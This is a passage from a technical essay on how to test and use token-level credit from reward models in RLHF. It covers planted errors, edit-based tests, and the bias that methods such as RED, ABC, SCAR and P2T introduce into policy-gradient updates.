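The explanations generally located these errors better than the milder ones that translators had marked, with gains of up to nearly 30 per cent in Recall@K. Hallucinations were the easiest to find for every metric. UniTE's explanations also located the other three types fairly well, and having both the source text and the reference helped with numbers. COMET's explanations were poor at locating errors in negations, names and numbers, although they had located the errors marked by translators about as well as UniTE's.

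Part of the success with hallucinations may come from chance. In the published example, the program also inserted words later in the sentence, so 13 of its 26 words are new. If K is the number of wrong words, a random ranking would average a Recall@K of 0.5 on that sentence. In the example with "Russia", only 1 of the 11 words is wrong, so a random ranking would average 0.09. A fair comparison between error types needs a measure that accounts for the share of wrong words, such as AUC.

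Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET misses small changes because it encodes the translation and the reference separately, and may represent two different numbers in much the same way. They conclude from the explanations that COMET doesn't penalize such errors severely enough. That may be true, and they cite other studies that point the same way. But the best explanation method for COMET was embedding similarity, which doesn't use the score. "Russia" and "Vietnam" are both country names, so their representations may be close, and the method could miss the swap even if COMET's score had fallen sharply.

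The paper doesn't report how often the score fell, so the test skips step 3. Scoring each translation before and after the corruption would show whether COMET or the explanation was at fault.

Even a correct starting text can contain something for the metric to penalize. Rei and colleagues left out translations that copied the reference exactly, so every remaining translation differed from its reference. In the "Russia" example, a man's name is "Grivory" in the translation and "Grigory" in the reference. A metric that compares the translation with the reference might reasonably give a lower score for that difference, but a highlight on "Grivory" would count as a false alarm in the test. Comparing the credits before and after the corruption avoids this problem, since the name is the same in both versions.

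### A wrong Fibonacci number

One of Nikulkov's examples shows a successful result. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. The prefix scores from TCRM, his specially trained reward model, drop sharply at the 10 and partly recover over the numbers that follow. An ordinary reward model's prefix scores are noisy throughout. This single example can't show how often the method works.

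The 13 is correct for its place in the sequence, but it doesn't follow from the 5 and 10 before it. A test should therefore check the credit at the 10 and leave out the later numbers, as with the steps after a first error in mathematics.

Nikulkov's example about the capital of Italy has a useful control. TCRM's score falls at first even when the words added after "Rome" are true, so a fall after a false addition could reflect the extra words. Nikulkov also scored "Rome, also known as The City of Love", and the false nickname reduced the score. Comparing it with the true nickname, "The Eternal City", isolates the effect of the error better than comparing it with plain "Rome", because the two nicknames are about the same length.

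### Four edits for one token

Planting an error requires a correct response, but researchers can also start from a flawed response and change the penalized token. They can change it in several ways, and each tests something different. The table uses the response "It is Sydney." to a question about Australia's capital.

| Edit | Text to score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "It is." | What would the score be without this word? |
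| Replace it with a null token | "It is ▢." | How much does the score depend on the content in this position? |
| Repair the error | "It is Canberra." | Does the reward model lower its score because the city is wrong? |
| Change it and regenerate the rest | "It is Canberra", then whatever the language model writes next | Would a different choice here have led to a better response? |

Deleting a word can show that it affected the score, but not that it was wrong. For example, deleting "not" from "Ibuprofen is not an antibiotic" makes the statement false, so the score should fall even though "not" was correct. Deletion can also break the grammar, and it moves every later token to an earlier position.

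Replacing a wrong token with a null token keeps the positions the same, but it can lead to the opposite conclusion from replacing it with the correct token. Suppose the reward model scores "It is Sydney." at −0.2, "It is ▢." at −0.9 and "It is Canberra." at 1.5. "Sydney" scores 0.7 points higher than the null token, because the model scores a wrong answer above no answer, but 1.7 points lower than "Canberra". Both differences are faithful to the reward model, but only the comparison with "Canberra" shows that it penalizes the error.

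Repairing an error is the most direct way to check whether it lowered the score, but the researcher needs to know the right answer. One repair can also require others. If the response continues "famous for its Opera House", correcting the city makes the rest of the sentence false. The researcher then has to rewrite that part too, and can no longer attribute the whole change in score to one word.

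Regeneration avoids that problem because the language model writes a new ending to fit the changed token. Zhang ranks this kind of evidence highest. However, as with TCRM's forecasts, the result depends on both the token and what the language model tends to write next.

Regeneration also takes a lot of computation. Suppose the scores of different endings have a standard deviation of 2, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.5 between two tokens. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.25 takes 128 endings for each token, or 256 in total. Repeating this for every token in a long response is impractical, so regeneration is better suited to checking a sample of tokens selected by a rule that needs less computation.

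### Two tokens that are wrong together

Suppose a response names the first person on the Moon as "Buzz Aldrin", and each first name or surname is one token. The reward model gives +1 to "Neil Armstrong" and −1 to any other combination. Correcting only the first name gives "Neil Aldrin", and correcting only the surname gives "Buzz Armstrong". Both still score −1, so neither token seems to matter, although correcting both raises the score by 2 points.

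Other tests of the same two tokens give different results:

| Test | Effect of "Buzz" | Effect of "Aldrin" |
|---|---|---|
| Repair one token in "Buzz Aldrin" | 0 | 0 |
| Plant one wrong token in "Neil Armstrong" | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value, which averages over both orders | −1 | −1 |
| Change the token and regenerate the rest | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, a language model that has written "Neil" then writes "Armstrong", so changing the first name recovers both points. Once the model has written "Buzz", no surname can make the answer correct. Regeneration therefore attributes the entire loss of points to the first wrong token. An annotator would probably mark both names, which matches the second and third rows.

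The extra effect of repairing both tokens, beyond the sum of the separate effects, is the interaction:

$$R(\text{both repaired}) - R(\text{first repaired}) - R(\text{second repaired}) + R(\text{neither repaired})$$

Here the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is the whole effect of changing both tokens. A first-order estimate such as P2T's only adds the two tokens' separate effects, so it can't represent an interaction.

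Finding no effect from editing a single token is therefore weak evidence that the token doesn't matter. Testing every pair would reveal interactions like this one, but a 1,000-token response has 499,500 pairs. Editing whole names, dates and claims is more practical. Repairing "Buzz Aldrin" as one unit recovers the 2 points.

### Scores for text with holes in it

The main objection to deletion and null tokens is that they produce text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Preference data contains complete and mostly fluent responses. If the score falls after a researcher blanks out a word, the researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the missing content or the strange gap caused the drop.

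This objection applies strongly to SCAR. Its Shapley formula gives equal total weight to each possible number of other segments present, from none to all of them. With ten segments, only a tenth of the weight goes to comparisons in which the rest of the response is intact. The rest goes to comparisons in which at least one other segment is missing, and often several are.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that letting the language model fill in the missing segments would be better than leaving them blank. Doing this well would be slow, and it would also be difficult because a language model generates text from left to right and can't easily produce a missing opening that fits a fixed ending.

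Wu and colleagues chose the padding token for P2T because the reward model already has a representation for it, unlike for an invented vector. The token rarely appears inside responses, so it carries little content there, but it also makes the altered text unusual. Some Qwen models also use it to mark the boundary between documents, so a reward model might treat it as a sign that the text has ended mid-sentence.

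P2T's shortcut partly avoids the problem because it calculates the gradient on the original response and never scores the padded text. But it still estimates the score the padded text would get, so a perfect estimate would include any penalty for that text being strange.

A researcher can measure that penalty by also replacing harmless words. If replacing "the" with a padding token lowers the score by 1.5 points, a drop of 1.6 points for an important word means very little. It also helps to try several null tokens, because an effect that appears with only one of them probably comes from that token.

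It is safer to compare texts that could both occur naturally, and repairs and planted errors usually allow this. For broader changes, a language model can rewrite the whole response, but it may also improve the style or fix a typo. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) addresses this problem when measuring how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as sentiment or complexity. The language model rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites removes much of the bias because both have been through the rewriter.

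The same idea could work for factual errors. Suppose a flawed response scores 1.0, a rewrite without the error scores 2.5, and a second rewrite that restores the error scores 1.8. Comparing the original response with the corrected rewrite gives a penalty of 1.5 points for the error. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.7, so the other 0.8 came from the rewriting. The second comparison doesn't show which token deserves the penalty, but it gives a better estimate of whether the reward model penalized the error at all, which step 3 requires.

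Researchers can also control what the model learns instead of editing responses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted words in the training data of text classifiers that gave away the correct label, so that the classifiers would learn to rely on them. A faithful attribution method should then rank those words highest, but some popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

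A similar test for token credit would add an arbitrary word, such as "indeed", to the preferred response in many training pairs and train a reward model on them. After confirming that the model gives higher scores to responses containing "indeed", the researcher would check whether RED, ABC, SCAR and P2T assign the credit to that word. The test measures faithfulness separately from localization, since "indeed" isn't an error. Its weakness is that one conspicuous word is much easier to trace than a judgment about whether an argument is coherent.

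### The first wrong token in a real failure

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes language models make on their own. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked in real failures for the decisive token, the earliest token at which the response departs from a correct path. In one mathematics problem, this token was a 0 that a small model wrote instead of a 1 after "1.4" when estimating 1.0175 to the power of 20.

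Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The proposals agreed more than 86 per cent of the time on every benchmark, and the annotators approved more than 86 per cent of the majority choices. But proposals up to three tokens apart counted as agreement, which is a loose standard when the neighbouring digit is correct. The annotators also judged the models' proposals instead of searching for the error themselves, so the approval rate may be too high.

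Tan and colleagues then used a regeneration test to look for a replacement token that would put the response back on a correct path. Most failures did not yield a usable pair of tokens.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

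About one failure in five qualified. The selection was strict, so a failure that didn't qualify could still have a decisive token. Among other conditions, the model had to give the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the replacement. But Tan and colleagues say their method can't yet handle failures that build up over several steps, and a check limited to single wrong tokens would miss those too.

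The main part of their method explains why the model preferred the wrong token. It starts from the difference between the model's raw scores for the two candidates, called logits:

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{replacement})$$

It then traces this difference back through the network to earlier tokens. In one example, the prompt forbids commas but the model writes one. The method shows that the word "commas" in the prompt had too little influence on a 0.6B model, while in a 4B model it counted clearly against writing a comma. On average, masking about two of the most influential input tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error, so the attributions seem to reflect what drove the choice. The attributions worked less well in mathematics, where they left a substantial share of the failures unexplained.

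These attributions concern the language model that wrote the response, so they don't show where a reward model's score came from. But the pairs of tokens would make good tests of token credit. A researcher could let the language model continue from each token and score both full responses. The two responses would be identical up to a known position, and the mistake would be one the model actually made. If the flawed response scores lower, RED's credit should drop at or soon after that position.

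### Replaying a response with the checker's information

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MRTPO, a method that edits the prompt and leaves the response unchanged. MRTPO is for training with several automatic checkers, called verifiers. For a database query, one verifier might check the format, another whether the query runs, and a third whether it returns the right result. Each verifier has some information that can be written as text, such as the required format, an error message or a reference answer.

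MRTPO feeds the same response through the language model twice. One prompt includes the information from all the verifiers, and the other leaves out the information from verifier $k$. At each token, the method compares the model's predictions under the two prompts, $p_t^{\text{all}}$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

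$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}}$$

A token's relevance is 0 if the information makes no difference to the model's prediction and 1 if the predictions with and without it have nothing in common. In one example, a query reads from a table called "telefone" when the right name is "phone". If the model gives "telefone" a probability of 0.9 and "phone" 0.1 without the error message, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it, the relevance of that token is 0.73. When Zhai and colleagues removed the error message, the real scores were also highest around the wrong table name.

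The objection about holes in the text doesn't apply because the response stays intact. Both prompts also contain the other verifiers' information, so the comparison isn't simply between a short prompt and a long one.

Zhai and colleagues checked the positions on 192 responses from each of two models. The prompts contained constraints such as ending with a given phrase, so the researchers knew which part of the response each checker reads. The table compares that part's share of the relevance with its share of the tokens.

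| Constraint | Qwen2.5-7B: relevance | Qwen2.5-7B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: relevance | Qwen3-4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% | 41.4% | 4.0% |
| Quotation marks | 12.3% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| Keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 45.7% |
| All satisfied constraints | 27.6% | 10.1% | 33.0% | 11.7% |
| All violated constraints | 17.7% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

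(The first four rows cover constraints that the response satisfied.)

The relevance is clearly better placed than an even spread would be, but most of it still falls outside the part that the checker reads. In the row for violated constraints, which matters most for locating errors, 82 per cent falls outside for one model and 93 per cent for the other. Some of that relevance may still be sensibly placed. For example, when a response lacks the required quotation marks, the relevance moves to its opening token, where the first mark should have been. Relevance can therefore mark the position of an omission, which error spans can't do.

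A correct token can have high relevance. The score has no sign, so a token that satisfies a constraint can rank as high as one that violates it. A reference answer can also change the model's predictions where the response was already correct. If the reference query lists two tables in a different order, the model may favour that order, and the table names in a correct query would look relevant.

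Zhai and colleagues list the need for written information as a limitation. An ordinary RLHF reward model produces only a score, so there is nothing to add to the prompt or remove from it unless annotators wrote down what was wrong with the response.

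## How misplaced credit enters the policy update

Planted errors and edits can show that a credit rule penalizes the wrong token, but the damage depends on how training uses the credits. For each token, most algorithms use the sum of the credits from that token to the end of the response. In this sum, a misplaced credit may cancel out or push the model towards the wrong token.

### From credits to updates

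The sum is the return-to-go, $G_t$. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the language model, uses it to weight each token:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, and the gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely. A positive $G_t$ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. (The formula leaves out the penalty for drift from the starting model.)

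*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists this formula beside one that weights every token by the response's total reward. The two formulas give the same result on average if a token cannot change the rewards of earlier tokens. RED meets that condition, but ABC and SCAR do not.

The table gives the weights for "It is Sydney.", calculated from the credits in the earlier example:

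| | It | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| RED | −0.20 | −0.70 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| ABC | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| SCAR, two segments | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

These weights can rank the tokens very differently from the credits. ABC's largest penalty was on the full stop, but its largest weight is on "It". SCAR gave "Sydney" no credit, but that token's weight is −0.80, the same as the full stop's. Researchers who measure localization should therefore test the return-to-go as well as the credits.

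### Prefix differences: misplaced credit becomes noise

The intermediate prefix scores in RED's credits cancel in this sum:

$$G_t = R(x,y) - R(x,y_{<t})$$

The subtracted term is the prefix score just before token $t$, which does not depend on the token the model chooses next. In the example, this score is 0.8 before the city's name. If "Sydney" leads to a final score of −0.2 and "Canberra" to 1.5, their weights are −1.0 and +0.7, a difference of 1.7. Even if the prefix score were a nonsensical 5, the weights would be −5.2 and −3.5, still 1.7 apart.

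A term with this property is called a baseline, and it has no effect on the expected gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the short proof. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the possible next tokens and $b(s)$ for the baseline:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

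The probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing every possible token down by the same amount changes nothing. Schulman and colleagues prove this more generally for any baseline that depends only on what came before the action. They also show that rewards built from differences, as RED's are, reduce to the original return minus such a baseline. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for RED by showing that the method leaves each token's true advantage unchanged.

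The placement of RED's credits therefore affects the noise in training but not its average direction. Whether the prefix scores are meaningless or excellent, the average direction is the same as with the single score. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, which lead to final scores of 1 and 0. The table shows the update to the log-odds of the better token after a single sample, for three prefix scores.

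| Prefix score | If the model samples the better token | If it samples the worse token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0, as with the single score | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1.00 | +1.50 | +0.25 | 1.25 |

A prefix score of 0.5, the average of the two outcomes, removes all the noise. A prefix score of 3 makes the better token less likely whenever the model samples it, and raises its probability by a larger amount whenever the model samples the worse one. The average update is still right, but training would need 25 times as many samples as with the single score to estimate it equally well. Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models have erratic prefix scores, so the number of extra samples needed could be substantial.

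The same algebra applies to a robustness test in the RED paper. Li and colleagues added random noise to every credit except the last, then adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. In the return-to-go for token $t$, the noise on later tokens cancels against that adjustment, leaving only the noise on earlier tokens. This noise averages zero whatever the model writes, so it doesn't change the expected gradient either. RED still beat the single score in that test, which is consistent with the theory, but the result doesn't show whether the original credits were in the right places.

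Li and colleagues also combined RED with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO. RLOO compares each response's total reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). RED's total is the original score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response in the group, so it cancels out of the comparison and RED should have no effect. Li and colleagues did find differences, so either their version used the credits token by token or the differences were due to chance.

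The cancellation can fail in PPO when the algorithm replaces the later part of the return with estimates from an inaccurate critic. The prefix scores also no longer cancel exactly if the return discounts later rewards.

Han and Hu describe another exception, in which a cap on sample weights means that adding a constant to every reward does change the expected gradient. The copy of the model that writes the responses often differs slightly from the copy being trained, so algorithms weight each sample by its probability under the training copy divided by its probability under the writing copy, and usually cap that ratio. Suppose the writing copy gives the two tokens in the last example equal probability, but the training copy gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8. By our calculation, with a cap of 1.1, a prefix score of 3 changes an expected update of 0.22 by 0.06.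 The effect is small here, but it grows in proportion to the prefix score.

### Attention: the update can favour the worse token

ABC also keeps the total for each response unchanged. Its return-to-go is

$$G_t = R(x,y) - R(x,y)\sum_{k<t}\alpha_k(y)$$

The subtracted term can depend on the token chosen at position $t$, even though it looks like another baseline. The reward model calculates both the score and the attention weights from the finished response, so a different token at $t$ can change the shares of the tokens before it. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains that a term that depends on the chosen action can't move outside the sum in the proof above, so it may bias the gradient. The application to ABC and the example that follows are ours.

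Suppose a response has two tokens and the first is fixed. The second can be a good token, which leads to a final score of 1.0, or a bad one, which leads to 0.8. The reward model puts 0.5 of its attention on the good token and 0.9 on the bad one.

| | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attention on the second token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Credit left on the first token | 0.50 | 0.08 |
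| Return-to-go for the second token | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| The same after subtracting 0.9 from both scores | +0.05 | −0.09 |

The response with the good token scores 0.2 higher, but half of its score goes to the first token, where it cannot influence the choice of the second. The response with the bad token scores lower, but nine tenths of its score goes to the bad token. The update favours the bad token because it received more attention.

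PPO's critic would not correct this. If the two tokens are equally likely, an accurate critic predicts their average return-to-go, 0.61. Subtracting it leaves an advantage of −0.11 for the good token and +0.11 for the bad one. More samples wouldn't help either, because the error doesn't average out. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

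Centering the scores before applying the attention weights helps in this example. The average of 1.0 and 0.8 is 0.9, so the centered scores are +0.1 and −0.1. Multiplying by the attention weights gives +0.05 and −0.09, and the update now favours the good token. Many implementations also normalize the advantages, but only after applying the attention weights. Subtracting the same number from 0.50 and 0.72 at that point leaves them in the wrong order.

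Like ABC's ranking of planted errors, the direction of its update depends on an arbitrary constant in the scores. If a developer subtracts a constant $m$ from every score, the good token's lead over the bad one is

$$0.5\,(1.0 - m) - 0.9\,(0.8 - m) = 0.4\,m - 0.22$$

The lead is positive only if $m$ is above 0.55. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way could therefore train the language model in opposite directions.

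Centering does not always work either. Suppose there is a third, equally likely token that leads to a score of −0.9 and has an attention weight of 0.5. The average score is then 0.3, and the three centered scores are 0.7, 0.5 and −1.2. After multiplying by attention, the good token gets 0.35, the bad one 0.45 and the new one −0.60. Training correctly discourages the worst token but still reinforces the second best more than the best. Centering over a batch of different prompts is even less reliable, because both answers to an easy prompt may score far above the batch average.

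The bias in a token's update depends on how much of the score goes to the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, so its return-to-go is the full score and its update is unbiased. If ABC assigns nearly all the credit to the final full stop, as in the film review from Cao and colleagues, almost every token's return-to-go is nearly the full score. The misplaced credit is then almost harmless, because training proceeds much as it would without redistribution. Attention that falls on the important words in the middle of a response can do more harm, because it changes the return-to-go for the tokens that follow them.

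Chan and colleagues often mix the two kinds of reward, distributing a fraction $\beta$ of the score across tokens according to attention and giving the rest at the last token. This makes the bias proportional to $\beta$. In the two-token example without centering, the good token is favored if $\beta$ is below about 0.48.

SCAR has the same problem in principle, because the Shapley value of an early segment depends on the segments after it. With two segments, changing the second one changes its credit by

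$$\Delta c_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta v(\{1,2\}) + \Delta v(\{2\})\big]$$

Half of the change in the second segment's credit comes from the change in the complete response's score, and half from the change in the score of the second segment with the first one blanked out. For example, suppose a response begins "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes," and the next sentence can start with either "She" or her full name. Compared with the full name, "She" might raise the complete score by 0.2 because it reads better, but lower the score of the second sentence alone by 0.6 because nobody can tell who "she" is. SCAR then gives the sentence 0.2 less credit if it starts with "She", even though that version is better. Cao and colleagues distributed 80 per cent of the score by Shapley values in two of their three tasks and all of it in the third, summarization, so the bias could have affected all three.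 Whether it did would depend on how often the two scores change in opposite directions.

### P2T: nothing cancels, but little can move

P2T doesn't add up later credits. Wu and colleagues first calculate an advantage $\hat{A}$ for the whole response from its final answer, as in GRPO, and then add each token's credit to it:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A} + \kappa \, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the step reward $R_s$ plus the top-up $\eta\, w_i R_s$, and $\kappa$ is 1 by default. Each credit enters the update at its full value, so no later term cancels an error in the influence estimate. The step reward, which every token in the step shares, limits the effect of such an error.

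Suppose a three-token step has a reward of −0.6, the strength $\eta$ is 0.5, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the third token is the error, these weights are sensible because they give it the largest share. The table compares them with the same weights in reverse order, which wrongly give the largest share to the first token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared step reward | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
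| Credit with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −0.63 | −0.66 | −0.81 |
| Credit with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Reversing the weights changes two credits by 0.18 each, less than a third of the shared reward. The effect is usually much smaller in a realistic step. Because the weights sum to 1, the top-ups in a step with this reward sum to −0.3, however many tokens it has. The shared part sums to −60 in a 100-token step, so the top-ups would be 0.5 per cent of the total even if they were all on the wrong token.

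Wu and colleagues call the shared reward a baseline because it limits the disturbance from noisy influences. Unlike a policy-gradient baseline, it depends on the tokens in the step, so it changes the expected update. This change is intended, since it adds the process reward model's score to the information from the final answer. If the process reward model penalizes a correct step, every token in that step is wrongly penalized, and better weights within the step would barely help.

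The top-ups matter more when the two parts of the advantage nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt. If five have the right final answer, each gets an advantage of about +0.77. When one of these five contains the step above, the sensible weights give the step's tokens +0.14, +0.11 and −0.04, so training discourages only the third token, which is the error. The reversed weights give −0.04, +0.11 and +0.14, so training reinforces the error and discourages the first token, which is correct.

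Like ABC, the top-ups can give more credit to the worse of two tokens. Suppose one token leads to a step reward of 0.6 and has no influence, so its weight is 0, while another leads to a step reward of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.7. The first token's credit is 0.60 and the second's is 0.675. A top-up can never exceed half of the step reward, so when step rewards are positive, this reversal is possible only if the better token's reward is less than 1.5 times the other's. ABC has no such limit, since its weights can shrink a token's credit almost to zero.

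Wu and colleagues attribute more than half of P2T's gain in accuracy to the top-ups, which is surprising given these small numbers. Either a few tokens have a large effect, or something other than accurate placement contributes to the gain.

### What the optimal-policy claims promise

To support their claims about the optimal policy, the papers on RED, ABC and SCAR all appeal to a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The theorem concerns extra rewards of the form

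$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 here), and $\Phi$, the potential, is a number attached to each situation. Adding such rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains why: the potential lowers the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, so it doesn't alter their order. If the potential also depends on the action, this no longer holds without a correction.

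RED satisfies the theorem because its potential, the prefix score, depends only on the text so far, and the potential of a finished response is zero. Each of RED's rewards depends on the previous state as well as the current one, which Li and colleagues worry breaks a standard assumption. It doesn't, because in text generation the current state contains all the earlier text.

ABC's proof is weaker. Chan and colleagues define the potential as the final score multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. In the two-token example, the potential after the first token would have to be 0.50 if the good token comes next and 0.08 if the bad one does, but a single situation can't have two potentials. The proof avoids this by treating the rest of the response as whatever the language model would write from that point. That continuation is unique only if the model always picks its most likely token,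 and during training it samples instead.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports a similar failure in an earlier method for turning arbitrary rewards into potentials. That method seemed to preserve the optimal policy until Behboudian and colleagues proved that it did so only for the first action in a sequence. ABC's updates are likewise unbiased for the first token and potentially biased for later ones, though the two methods work differently.

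Cao and colleagues cite the theorem for SCAR but never define a potential. They instead prove that SCAR gives every complete response the same total reward as before, which is enough to show that the best policy is unchanged. The same argument works for ABC when its total matches the original score, so Chan and colleagues reach the right conclusion even though their proof has a gap.

Equal totals keep the ranking of policies the same, but they do not guarantee that an algorithm based on the return-to-go will find the best one. In the two-token example, always choosing the good token earns a total of 1.0 under ABC and always choosing the bad one earns 0.8, as with the single score, so the first policy is still optimal. Yet ABC's expected update to the log-odds of the good token is $-0.22\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so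 training would end up choosing the bad token even with unlimited samples and small steps. Weighting every token by the response's total would remove the bias, but it would also undo the redistribution.

The example shows a possible downside to using ABC to obtain a policy that maximizes reward, although Chan and colleagues conclude that there "could be no downside." Their conclusion requires training to converge on an optimal policy, and they acknowledge elsewhere that it may not reach the global optimum. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the theorem doesn't establish how good the model will be by then. It also doesn't account for the noise that bad prefix scores would add to RED's updates. For all three methods, the optimal policy is the one with the highest score from the reward model, which may be a poor policy if the reward model misses errors.

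Developers can measure the bias by sampling many responses to one prompt, calculating the average update with the single score and with the redistributed credits, and repeating with more samples. For RED without a learned critic or capped ratios, the difference between the two averages should shrink towards zero. If a difference remains for ABC or SCAR, it is bias, and comparing it with the single-score update would show whether it is large enough to matter.

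## What a benchmark gain shows about the credit

Developers of redistribution rules mostly judge them by training a language model and checking whether its responses improve. But redistribution also changes how early in a response the rewards arrive and how large the updates are, and either change could improve the responses even if the penalties missed the real errors. A training result is therefore evidence about where the penalties fell only if the credits being compared differ in little else.

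### Training results for ABC, RED and SCAR

Chan and colleagues tested ABC with PPO on three tasks: writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, summarizing Reddit posts with the 6B model GPT-J, and single-turn dialogue with a 7B OpenLLaMA model. They kept the total reward and the PPO settings the same for every method, and included a control that spread the score evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average score during training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

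| Task | Single score | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, ABC beat the single score by 0.77, and the even spread beat the single score by 0.66. So about 86 per cent of ABC's gain was available without any information about individual tokens.

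The film reviews are better evidence that the attention weights help. On that task, the even spread did worse than the single score, while ABC reached the single score's best level in fewer than half as many steps. When Chan and colleagues took the attention weights from the language model instead of the reward model, training went only about as well as with the single score, so the reward model's own weights seem to have helped. But the reward was for positive sentiment, so useful weights could just have fallen on words like "wonderful". The result is also hard to reconcile with the film review from Cao and colleagues, where ABC's credits were almost the same as the single score. Either that example is unusual or ABC's advantage came from something else.

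In question answering, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues trained on prompts from the Nectar dataset and report these test scores from the reward model:

| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.01 | 4.16 | not reported | 4.50 |

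With LLaMA 3, ABC did not improve the model. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights do not capture the reward model's true credits and so misguided the training. They didn't test this explanation, which would require measuring which tokens received the credit. The cause could also be the bias in ABC's updates, which depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, or PPO settings that suited the other methods better.

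Cao and colleagues trained with five random seeds and report final test scores:

| Task | Single score | Even spread | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR also reportedly beat ABC on all three tasks. On summaries, spreading the reward evenly raised the score by only 0.08 over using a single score, so spreading alone can't explain SCAR's gain of 2.75. This is good evidence that the choice of credits can affect the reward model's score, but not that SCAR's penalties fell on errors.

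The two sets of results conflict on the even spread. Chan and colleagues found it worse than the single score on film reviews and better in dialogue, while Cao and colleagues, using Chan and colleagues' code, found the opposite on both tasks. One paper averages over training and the other reports final scores, so a method that learns quickly but finishes lower could rank differently in the two. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to give much weight to small differences. Cao and colleagues' five training runs for the instruction task also vary surprisingly little, with margins of only 0.00 to 0.01.

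Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, come closer to linking attribution with training. As Cao and colleagues describe the method, it estimates token rewards with interpretability techniques, then uses an outer search to learn how to combine them. A search like this can find a combination that trains well but doesn't locate errors. A researcher would have to measure separately how well several combinations locate errors, then check whether the ones that locate them better also train better.

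### When the same reward model does the scoring

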